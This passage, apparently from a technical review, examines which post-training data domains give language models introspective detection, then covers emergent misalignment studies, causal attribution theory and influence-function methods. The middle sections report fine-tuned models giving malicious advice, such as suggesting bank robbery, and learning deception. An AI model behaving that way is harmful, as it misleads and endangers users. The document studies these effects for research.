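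Safety data produced the opposite result, with the lowest detection score of any domain, 3.8, but a naming rate of 6.0 per cent, close to that of the full mixture. The model must have detected at least the 6.0 per cent of injections that it reported and named, so it must also have given false alarms in at least 2.2 per cent of the other trials, which partly explains its low score.

Separate experiments on Gemma3-27B suggest why the measures differ. Detection worked best when the team injected concepts near the middle of the network, while the model's ability to name a concept when forced to guess kept improving as they moved the injection towards the last layers. If detection and naming rely on mostly different parts of the model, training data could improve one without the other. The finding that every domain is sufficient is then about detecting an injected concept and does not extend to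 naming it.

### The contrast between answers

Changing the subject of the preference pairs made fairly little difference to detection. Macar and colleagues also kept the pairs and changed the training method, which made a large one. For a request $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

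Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. So $r$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss depends only on the difference between $r(y_w)$ and $r(y_l)$. Before the first update, both are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises $r(y_w)$ to 5 and lowers $r(y_l)$ to −5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.31.

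| Training | Detection score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT copy) | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed pairs | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, kept close to the starting model | −15.6 |

For the shuffled run, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in each pair with a probability of one half. The model trained on the same requests and answers as before, but the labels no longer reflected a consistent preference. At the start of training, swapping a pair exactly reverses the adjustment it causes, so the adjustments cancel out on average. The score ended near zero, as it would for a model that can't tell the two kinds of answer apart. When the team reversed every pair, the score fell well below its starting point.

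Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers also failed, so good answers alone don't teach detection, whatever their subject. The other contrastive loss worked as well as DPO. It penalises the model unless the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin, and it adds a second penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second penalty can't explain the success, because adding a similar one to supervised fine-tuning didn't help.

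All these runs used the same 5,000 pairs, yet their scores span 36 points. Removing a domain never lowered the score by more than 6.1 points. The evidence therefore points to the contrast between better and worse answers as the cause, whatever the answers are about. It doesn't show which difference between them matters, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how post-training produces the capability.

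The score also depends on $\beta$, which controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point. With the full mixture, the score was +14.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5. The team ran all the domain comparisons at 0.1, so they show what each domain can do at that setting.

A further experiment shows that the content of a contrast can also matter. The team applied DPO to five assistants that had already been through post-training, using sets of about 1,000 pairs written for the purpose. When the preferred answers affirmed that the model has something that works like inner states and the rejected answers denied it, detection improved in every model at the strength tested. Preferring emotional language mostly increased false alarms, and preferring tentative language had no effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data again didn't work. So a model can gain the capability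 from preference pairs in any ordinary domain, and further training on pairs about its own nature can strengthen it.

### A weaker result on Gemma, and none on Llama

Macar and colleagues repeated the basic DPO experiment on Gemma3-27B. They started from the pretrained version, which had a detection score of −2.7, because Google publishes no SFT version. Their best run raised the score to +4.6, closing about 18 per cent of the gap to Google's finished assistant, which scored +38.2. That run needed a $\beta$ of 0.005. With 0.1, the value that worked best on OLMo, Gemma scored −4.9.

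Skipping SFT doesn't fully explain the weak result, because DPO on OLMo's pretrained copy gave +8.4. Macar and colleagues suspect that Google's post-training included stages or data that they could not reproduce. They did not repeat the domain runs on Gemma, so the finding that every domain was sufficient and none necessary comes from a single model.

In the post-trained Gemma, the team found components that push the model to answer no by default and that an injection switches off. This pattern is much weaker in the pretrained version, which hints at what post-training changes. If the same is true of OLMo, training on code and training on multilingual text might both build such components, but the team examined them only in Gemma.

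Post-training alone isn't enough, either. *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 assistant. Its author tentatively concluded that the capability is specific to Anthropic's post-training and to very large models. The OLMo and Gemma results count against that conclusion, since both models are much smaller and neither comes from Anthropic, but they don't explain the failure on Llama.

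### Wrong advice in many domains

A year earlier, OpenAI researchers studying harmful behaviour had also found that the subject of the training data mattered little. Jan Betley and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI investigated whether the effect was specific to code.

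The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers separately, with three seeds per set, and did the same with secure and insecure code. They then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

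Training on wrong answers from any of the domains produced broad misalignment. The effect was similar across the eight advice domains and weaker for insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of the code data to the way they generated it. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Correct answers in the same domains did not cause misalignment, so the subject alone can't be responsible. As in the OLMo experiment, the subject of the answers mattered much less than the kind of answer the training favoured.

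To look for a common cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of components called features. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on the obviously wrong answers and insecure code. They tested the top 1,000 by strengthening each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

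Nine datasets on different subjects could have the same effect because each strengthened a feature that GPT-4o already had, and that feature influences answers on every subject. The OLMo experiment provides no comparable evidence that its eight domains act on the same internal component.

Misalignment of this kind is a disposition, or a tendency to behave in a certain way, rather than a capability. The experiment with the strengthened feature showed that the original GPT-4o could already write malicious answers, and fine-tuning changed how readily it did so. Wang and colleagues also tested only whether each domain was sufficient, and never trained a model on wrong answers from all the domains but one. Leaving one out would probably change little, since each domain was sufficient alone.

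### Later comparisons across domains

One explanation for the spread is that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, presented at ICLR 2026, found that a model can learn to misbehave only within the training domain, but that misbehaving across domains is a more stable and efficient solution. If so, many narrow datasets would lead to the same broad behaviour.

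Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of a request (its domain) from what the model is asked to do (its task). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each of the twelve combinations of three domains (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Misalignment spread fairly evenly across domains but much less evenly across tasks. It was usually strongest on the task the model had trained on, so a model trained to tutor badly on finance would also tutor badly on medicine, but would be less affected when criticising a piece of writing. A study that labelled its data only by domain would therefore miss the effect of task, which was the larger of the two.

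The starting model can matter even more. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, using one seed per combination, and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent counts as 0.5. The average change across datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, though some of Ministral's change may reflect damage to its general abilities. The same data was sufficient for misalignment in one model and had almost no effect in the other, possibly because LoRA reaches less of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture.

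The results also depended on the test questions. On the eight questions most studies use, the insecure-code dataset and a dataset of wrong mathematics both produced an average misalignment rate of zero. On the longer test, the code dataset increased discriminatory answers by 0.18 and the mathematics dataset increased deception by 0.31. Someone using only the eight questions would have concluded that neither domain was sufficient.

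*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier studies, including one by Wang and colleagues, had reported that a small amount of harmless data quickly reverses the effect. Most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. Datasets on different subjects can share a feature such as answer length, especially when one model generates them all, and comparing the domains with one another would not reveal it.

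## What the pattern does and does not show about causes

Even if a capability survives the removal of any one domain, we can't conclude that the data hardly matters. Nor can we call each domain its cause just because every domain produces the capability alone. A toy model shows why.

### A toy model with eight domains

Suppose there are eight domains of training data, and a model gains a capability exactly when it trains on any $k$ or more of them. Let $V(S)$ be 1 if training on the set of domains $S$ produces the capability and 0 otherwise. Training on none of the domains gives 0.

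If $k = 1$, any domain produces the capability alone, and leaving one out still leaves seven, so every domain is sufficient and none is necessary. If $k = 8$, the capability requires all eight domains, so every domain is necessary and none is sufficient. If $k$ is from 2 to 7, one domain is too few and seven are enough, so no domain is either necessary or sufficient. Macar and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of their results. The one in the caption fits this middle range, and the one in the main text fits $k = 1$.

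Now leave out one domain, $i$, from the full set $D$. For every $k$ from 1 to 7, the effect is

$$V(D) - V(D \setminus i) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Each of the eight domains has an effect of zero, although the model has the capability only because of the data. If $k = 8$, each domain has an effect of 1, and the effects add up to 8, which is eight times the effect of the whole dataset.

A zero effect also doesn't show how many domains a researcher would have to remove to destroy the capability. That number is $9 - k$, which is all eight if $k = 1$ but only two if $k = 7$. Removing one domain at a time gives the same result in both cases.

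### Overdetermined effects

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. The usual legal test, that A caused B if B would not have happened without A, fails in such cases. If two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, either one alone would have killed him, so by this test neither caused his death.

Mackie (1965) discusses this example in *Causes and Conditions*, starting from a simpler one, a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned stove could also have started a fire, and it wasn't sufficient, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. But it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire. Code has the same role in the toy model with $k = 4$. Code and three other domains together produce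 the capability, but those three alone don't, and other groups of four would also work.

For something to have caused a particular event, Mackie also requires that no sufficient set of conditions was present without it. The short circuit meets this requirement if nothing else could have started the fire that day. Code doesn't meet it in a model trained on all eight domains unless $k = 8$, because the other seven would have been enough. Neither bullet meets it, because each was redundant given the other, although the man would have lived if neither had hit him. Mackie thought that the ordinary idea of a cause doesn't settle such cases.

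Later writers tried to settle them with formal models. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), imagine two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. To test the first match, they suppose that the second was never lit and ask whether the fire then depends on the first. It does, so the first match is a cause, and by the same test so is the second. A researcher can do the same by removing other domains before testing the one of interest. Single-domain training removes all the other domains and compares a model trained on one domain with a model trained on none.

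By this definition, each match is a cause whether either alone would have burned the forest down or the fire needed both. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter version that separates the two cases. It lets a researcher hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but not change them. If either match was enough, only the two together are a cause, and each is part of it. If the fire needed both, each is a cause by itself. In the toy model, the stricter version makes any group of $9 - k$ domains a cause. If $k = 1$, the only cause is all eight domains together, and code is part of it. This is more accurate than either "code caused the capability" or "code had no effect".

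### Sharing out the credit

Another response to overdetermination is to divide the credit. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this for players who earn a reward together. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine adding the domains one at a time in a random order, training a model from the same starting point at each step, and crediting each domain with the improvement when it arrives. A domain's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For $n$ domains, this equals

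$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus i} \frac{V(S \cup i) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ of the other domains, $|S|$ is the number of domains in it, and the bottom of the fraction is the number of sets of that size.

In the toy model, the capability appears when the $k$th domain arrives, and that domain gets all the credit. Each of the eight domains comes $k$th in exactly an eighth of the 40,320 possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/8 for any $k$. The formula gives the same answer. A domain makes a difference only when it joins a set of $k - 1$ others, and the terms for those sets add up to 1, which the formula then divides by 8.

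Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure that does depend on it. If $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on something, that thing's degree of responsibility is $1/(N+1)$. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the toy model, a researcher would have to remove $8 - k$ other domains before the capability depended on code, so code's responsibility is $1/(9-k)$.

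| Domains needed ($k$) | One domain alone | One domain left out | Effect of leaving one out | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | Capability | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 to 7 | No capability | Capability | 0 | 1/8 | 1/7 to 1/2 |
| 8 | No capability | No capability | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |

The Shapley values always add up to 1, the effect of the whole dataset, so they divide the credit properly. Ghorbani and Zou justify the method by three conditions: a source that never changes the score gets zero, two sources that always contribute equally get the same value, and values for separate tests add up. Leave-one-out scores also meet all three conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou write that they don't. But unlike Shapley values, leave-one-out scores don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole dataset.

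A fair division of credit is useful for paying people who supply data, one of the uses Ghorbani and Zou had in mind. They also calculated values for whole sources, including 22 British health centres that supplied patient records for predicting disease. One centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, possibly because its patients differed from the general population. But a developer can't tell from a Shapley value of 1/8 whether deleting a domain would remove a capability, because the value is the same whether the domain is indispensable or any other could replace it. Responsibility differs between these cases, but computing it requires already knowing $k$.

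With eight domains, running both tests distinguishes $k = 1$ and $k = 8$ from each other and from the values between. This takes eight single removals and eight single-domain runs, plus the full run and the starting model. Identifying $k = 7$ would require removing each of the 28 possible pairs of domains, and identifying $k = 2$ would require training on each pair alone. Separating the values from 3 to 6 requires still larger groups. If the domains were interchangeable, as in the toy model, one run for each group size would be enough, but real domains differ.

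Eight domains have 256 subsets, including the empty one, and each added domain doubles that number. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, note that calculating the Shapley value exactly often takes exponential time. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it from a random sample of the orders in which data can be added, and stop adding data in an order once the score is close to that of the full dataset.

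Training on all 256 subsets is feasible for short post-training runs, though not for pretraining a large model. The introspection experiment covered 18 of the subsets, including the untrained starting copy. At 5,000 preference pairs each, the other 238 runs would use about 1.2 million pairs, the equivalent of less than five passes through the whole Dolci preference set. Repeating each run with several seeds would multiply that total.

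The 18 known results cover only the first and last steps of each order in which domains could be added. A domain added first raised the detection score by 15 to 26 points, while a domain added last raised it by 0.2 to 6. The domains therefore overlap heavily, but the runs don't show how quickly the gain shrinks between those steps.

### Looking for interactions in existing models

Two domains can also be worth more together than separately. For domains $i$ and $j$, a researcher can measure this interaction as

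$$V(\{i,j\}) - V(\{i\}) - V(\{j\}) + V(\varnothing).$$

In the toy model, the interaction is −1 if $k = 1$, because the second domain adds nothing to the first, and +1 if $k = 2$, because neither domain is enough without the other. A positive interaction is often called synergy.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated interactions in pretraining data from 52 existing open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the models' pretraining data into eight domains: books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and web text. They then fitted the models' results on 11 benchmarks, starting from a standard formula in which loss falls as the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ grow:

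$$L = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and $\beta$ sets how fast loss falls as data is added. The researchers first let $\beta$ vary with the mix of domains. On HumanEval, a programming test, $\beta$ was 0.45 for one full mixture and 0.18 for the same mixture without code. They then added a term for each pair of domains, which is zero if either is missing and otherwise depends mainly on the scarcer one. The term acts as if the model had trained on more or fewer tokens.

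The largest positive coefficients were 2.55 for code with science and 2.40 for code with mathematics. The clearest negative one was for mathematics with books. These coefficients are not gains in test scores, because each is the same for all benchmarks, while the size of the bonus on a particular benchmark also depends on how useful the two domains are for it.

The evidence that the mix of domains matters is much stronger than the evidence that particular pairs of domains do. On HumanEval, a formula using only model size and total tokens explained 41 per cent of the variation in results among models not used to fit it. Letting the effect of data vary by domain raised this to 92 per cent. Adding pairs of domains to the formula raised the median share explained across benchmarks only from 90.6 to 91.2 per cent.

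Isolating the interaction between code and mathematics requires models trained with both, with neither, and with each alone. Thirty of the 52 models come from DataDecide, a series that includes controlled removals of data. Some of its mixtures leave out code, and others leave out both code and mathematics, but the paper lists none that leaves out only mathematics. The estimate of what code does without mathematics therefore depends on comparing models that also differ in other ways. Hamidieh and colleagues describe their coefficients as associations, not as proof that one domain changes the effect of another.

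They also trained new models with 30 million and 150 million parameters on the mixtures their formula predicted to be best or worst for three benchmarks. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst every time. However, at 30 million parameters, an equal mixture of all domains beat both on one benchmark. At 150 million, even the predicted worst mixture for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, beat the equal mixture. The predictions used only the effects of individual domains, so these runs didn't test the synergy between pairs.

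Hamidieh and colleagues leave open whether the same pairs work together in post-training. In the introspection experiment, the domains mostly duplicated one another instead of working together.

### Four explanations of the same result

Even if an experiment establishes that $k = 1$, it doesn't show why any one domain is enough. At least four explanations fit, and more than one may be true.

All the domains may share an ingredient, just as the bus and the tram in the commuter example could replace each other but both crossed the same bridge. Preference pairs about code, science and cooking might all favour answers that correct a false assumption in the question, and those pairs might be what teaches the capability. Answer length is another candidate. To test an ingredient, researchers can label the data by whether it has that ingredient instead of by subject, then remove the pairs that have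 it from all eight domains at once and replace them with other pairs on the same subjects. If the capability disappears, the ingredient was necessary even though no single domain was. However, researchers have to guess the ingredient before they can run this test.

The capability may come from the training method, whatever the data. Researchers can test this by changing the method while keeping the data, then removing the information from the data while keeping the method. Macar and colleagues ran both tests. Besides the failed runs described earlier, they tried supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answers, which gave a detection score of −16.2. The capability therefore seems to need both a method that contrasts answers and data with a consistent preference.

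Running DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer always has fewer commas could show whether any consistent preference can give a model the capability. If the model gained it, that would favour the training method as the explanation, while a negative result would favour an ingredient shared by ordinary preference data. In the closest existing evidence, a preference for tentative language did not improve the capability in five assistants that had already been through post-training. This counts against the idea that any consistent preference works, but it may not apply to a model gaining the capability for the first time.

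The shuffled run is also a better baseline for sufficiency than the starting model. DPO on all domains raised the score by 25.9 points, but DPO with shuffled preferences raised it by 12.1 points, to +0.6. Almost half of the rise therefore came from the model no longer doing worse than chance, which doesn't require it to detect anything. Training on safety data alone gave a score of +3.8. The paper gives margins of 2.7 and 2.8 points for the safety and shuffled runs, so the difference could be due to chance, and the claim that every domain is sufficient is weakest for safety.

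A small amount of any data may also be enough. Suppose the capability needs 600 preference pairs on any subject, and a researcher divides 5,000 pairs equally among eight domains. Each domain has 625 pairs, so each is sufficient and none is necessary. If the same pairs are divided into 80 narrower topics, each topic has about 62 and none is sufficient. The result changes only because the pieces are smaller. If the researcher instead adds pairs on the same topic until every run has 5,000, even the narrowest topic will be sufficient, provided enough pairs on it exist.

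Researchers can test this by training on increasing amounts of each domain, for example 50, 200, 600 and 2,000 pairs, and on the same amounts of the mixture. If performance rises at about the same amount of data in every case, the amount matters rather than the subject. If it rises at very different amounts, the model can learn the capability from less data in some domains than in others, even if it passes with enough data from any of them.

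Finally, the starting model may already have the ability, and training may only bring it out. The failed supervised and shuffled runs rule out the possibility that any training at all would do this, but any ordinary preference training still might.

One way to test whether a model has a hidden ability is to make a change so small that it is unlikely to create a new one. Macar and colleagues trained a single list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of the finished Gemma assistant at one layer. They trained it on 400 injected concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms, so the assistant could detect far more of the concepts than it normally reported. In a separate test, suppressing the internal pattern that leads the assistant to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to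 7.3 per cent.

Both tests used a model that had already been through post-training, so they don't show whether it had the ability before. The pretrained Gemma has a weaker version of the detection mechanism, which suggests that post-training builds at least part of it. To test this for OLMo, researchers could train a similar list of numbers on the copy from just before DPO. If detection appeared, DPO probably brings out an ability that is mostly in place; otherwise, it probably adds something new.

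### Sufficient from which starting point

Macar and colleagues started from a copy of OLMo that had already been pretrained on trillions of tokens, including text on all eight subjects. They left code out of only a few thousand preference pairs, and the model could still program. Their result is that no domain is necessary in the preference data, which is a much weaker claim than that a model could do without that domain throughout training.

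Mackie makes the same point about causes in general. The question "What causes influenza?" can mean why some people catch it and others don't, and then the virus is part of the answer. It can also mean why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus can't explain that difference, because everyone in the comparison was exposed to it. A cause has to make the difference within some group, which Mackie calls the causal field. In a post-training experiment, the field consists of models with the same pretraining, so nothing they learned during pretraining can appear as a cause, however much the capability depends on it.

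A small change to the toy model shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose each domain adds one unit of the same skill, and the capability needs five units. A model trained from scratch needs five domains, so no single domain is sufficient. If pretraining has already supplied four units, any domain can add the fifth, and an experimenter will find that every domain is sufficient and none is necessary. If pretraining has supplied only three, the experimenter will find that no domain is sufficient. The domains teach the same thing in all three cases. Much the same happened in the phone-sized model, where science data seemed sufficient for school mathematics.

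The direct check is to repeat the eight removals and eight single-domain runs from several starting points, including models pretrained without one of the domains. Researchers can make such models, since some of DataDecide's mixtures contain no code. If DPO on mathematics or science still taught detection to a model that had never seen a program, that would show code is not needed at any stage of training, which the OLMo runs cannot establish.

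## How influence is estimated without retraining, and how accurate the estimates are

Retraining can test a handful of domains, but not each of the billions of documents a pretraining corpus can hold. Training-data attribution avoids most of the retraining by calculating a score for each document that estimates how much it contributed to some behaviour, usually measured as the loss on a test answer. The best-known scores come from influence functions. Statisticians developed these in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

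### Deriving the influence function

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula by changing how much one training example counts. Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example, $z$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

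Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$, because it cancels that example's share of the average.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this has to remain true as $\epsilon$ changes. The extra weight pulls the parameters towards values that suit $z$ better. As they move, the average loss over all the examples pulls them back. For a very small $\epsilon$, the two forces balance when

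$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Here $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, with one number for each parameter. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The parameters move only a little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the loss rises quickly there.

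The last step is to see how this movement changes the loss on a test answer $z'$. Multiplying the movement by the gradient for $z'$, and setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, gives the estimated effect of removing $z$:

$$\Delta L(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive result means that removing $z$ would raise the test loss, so $z$ helped. A negative result means that $z$ did harm.

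A model with one parameter shows how the formula works. The model gives the same number, $\theta$, as its answer to every question. Its loss on an example with correct answer $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta - y$ and the curvature $H$ is 1. Ten training answers have an average of 6, so training gives $\theta = 6$. One of the ten is 15, and the correct answer to the test question is 4. The estimated effect of removing the 15 is

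$$\tfrac{1}{10} \times (6-4) \times 1 \times (6-15) = -1.8.$$

Retraining on the other nine answers gives $\theta = 5$, which lowers the test loss from 2 to 0.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size. It isn't exact because it extends a straight line from the original model, but the true effect follows a curve.

### Approximating the curvature

Practical methods replace the Hessian with a smaller approximation. Many also compress the gradients by random projection, which multiplies each gradient, a long list of numbers, by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list. Gradients that were similar before compression remain similar afterwards.

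Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. It scores a training document by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient for the test answer. This takes little compute, but it treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, a gradient of the same size shifts the trained parameters only a hundredth as far in the sharper direction, and gradient similarity doesn't account for this difference.

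TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It finds the directions that are common among the gradients for the training documents and test questions, then gives those directions less weight. Otherwise, a few directions that many documents share would dominate every score.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) comes closer to the real Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient is the product of the layer's input and an error signal passed back from later layers. K-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so it can describe the layer's curvature with one small table for each. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million entries each.

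EK-FAC corrects part of the error from the independence assumption. It keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass through the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes the first use of influence functions on large language models, using EK-FAC as the approximation.

### Why the estimate is not the effect of removal

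The derivation assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of a neural network, because it has many good solutions and developers normally stop training it early. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers replace it with a related matrix called the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose curvature is never negative. They also add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of this matrix, a step called damping.

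*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured how far these changes take the estimate from the true effect of removing an example, and traced the difference to five sources. First, an influence function describes a small movement away from the finished model, whereas retraining starts from scratch and may reach a different solution. Second, damping holds the parameters close to their current values. Third, if training stopped early, retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer, which is unrelated to the missing example. The other two sources are calculation errors, one from the straight-line approximation and one from inverting the matrix only roughly.

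For each network, the researchers retrained 20 times, leaving out a different random example each time. The calculation errors turned out to be small. Most of the difference came from the other three sources, which means that the formula was answering a different question fairly accurately. Bae and colleagues write that question as

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

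where $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters when training stopped. $D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last term penalises moving the parameters. The solution is a model that does worse on $z$ but otherwise changes as little as possible. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

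They then compared influence estimates with three kinds of real result for five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
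| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence estimates barely predicted how a network trained from scratch without the example would behave, but they predicted the PBRF well. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats the damped formula as the exact influence on something other than the retrained network.

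Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. The PBRF is less suitable for finding where a capability came from. A high score suggests that the finished model would get worse at a task if someone adjusted it to do badly on a certain document, but a model that had never seen that document might have learned the same thing from other documents.

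### Datamodels

Researchers can also learn the effects of data from many real training runs. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced this approach, known as datamodels, in 2022. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's result on a test question, and fits a linear formula:

$$\hat f(w) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the subset contains example $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_i$ is the estimated effect of including that example. If models trained with a document score 62 on average, and models trained without it score 59, then $\beta_i$ is about 3. Because this method actually trains models without the document, the estimate avoids most of the problems that Bae and colleagues identified.

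The drawback is the amount of computation required. *TRAK*, by Park, Georgiev and colleagues, describes a choice between methods that need less computation but are inaccurate in deep networks and methods that work but require training thousands of models. Training that many models is possible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

Datamodels also led to the standard test of other attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly, and guessing would score about 0. The LDS depends only on the order, so a method could score 1 while predicting every effect at a tenth of its true size.

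### MAGIC: differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates exactly how a small change in an example's weight would have affected the result, by working back through every update the training algorithm made. This avoids having to approximate the curvature at the end of training.

A model with one parameter again shows the idea. It starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains on two examples, one with correct answer 4 and then one with correct answer 6. Each update moves $\theta$ halfway to the correct answer, first to 2 and then to 4. If the example with answer 4 has weight $w$, its update moves $\theta$ to $2w$, and the next update moves it to

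$$2w + \tfrac12(6-2w) = 3 + w.$$

The derivative with respect to $w$ is 1, so removing the example should lower the final $\theta$ by 1, from 4 to 3, and it does. The same calculation for the example with answer 6 gives a derivative of 2. Both updates moved $\theta$ by 2, but the later one halved the effect of the earlier one. The influence of an example therefore depends on when the model sees it and on the training that follows.

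Methods that use only the finished model would miss the influence of the example with answer 4. The final $\theta$ is also 4, so that example's gradient, and therefore its score, is zero.

The same principle applies to a real training run, which has thousands of updates and millions of parameters. An algorithm called REPLAY starts from the loss on a test question and applies the chain rule backwards through the run. This takes about as much compute as training the model and gives the derivative for every training example. To predict the effect of removing any set of examples, the researcher adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign.

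MAGIC can precisely predict what one particular run would have produced with different data because it keeps the initial parameters and data order fixed. As Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, training on the same data can produce different models, and no score for a document can predict that random variation. Estimating a document's average effect would require repeating the calculation for several seeds.

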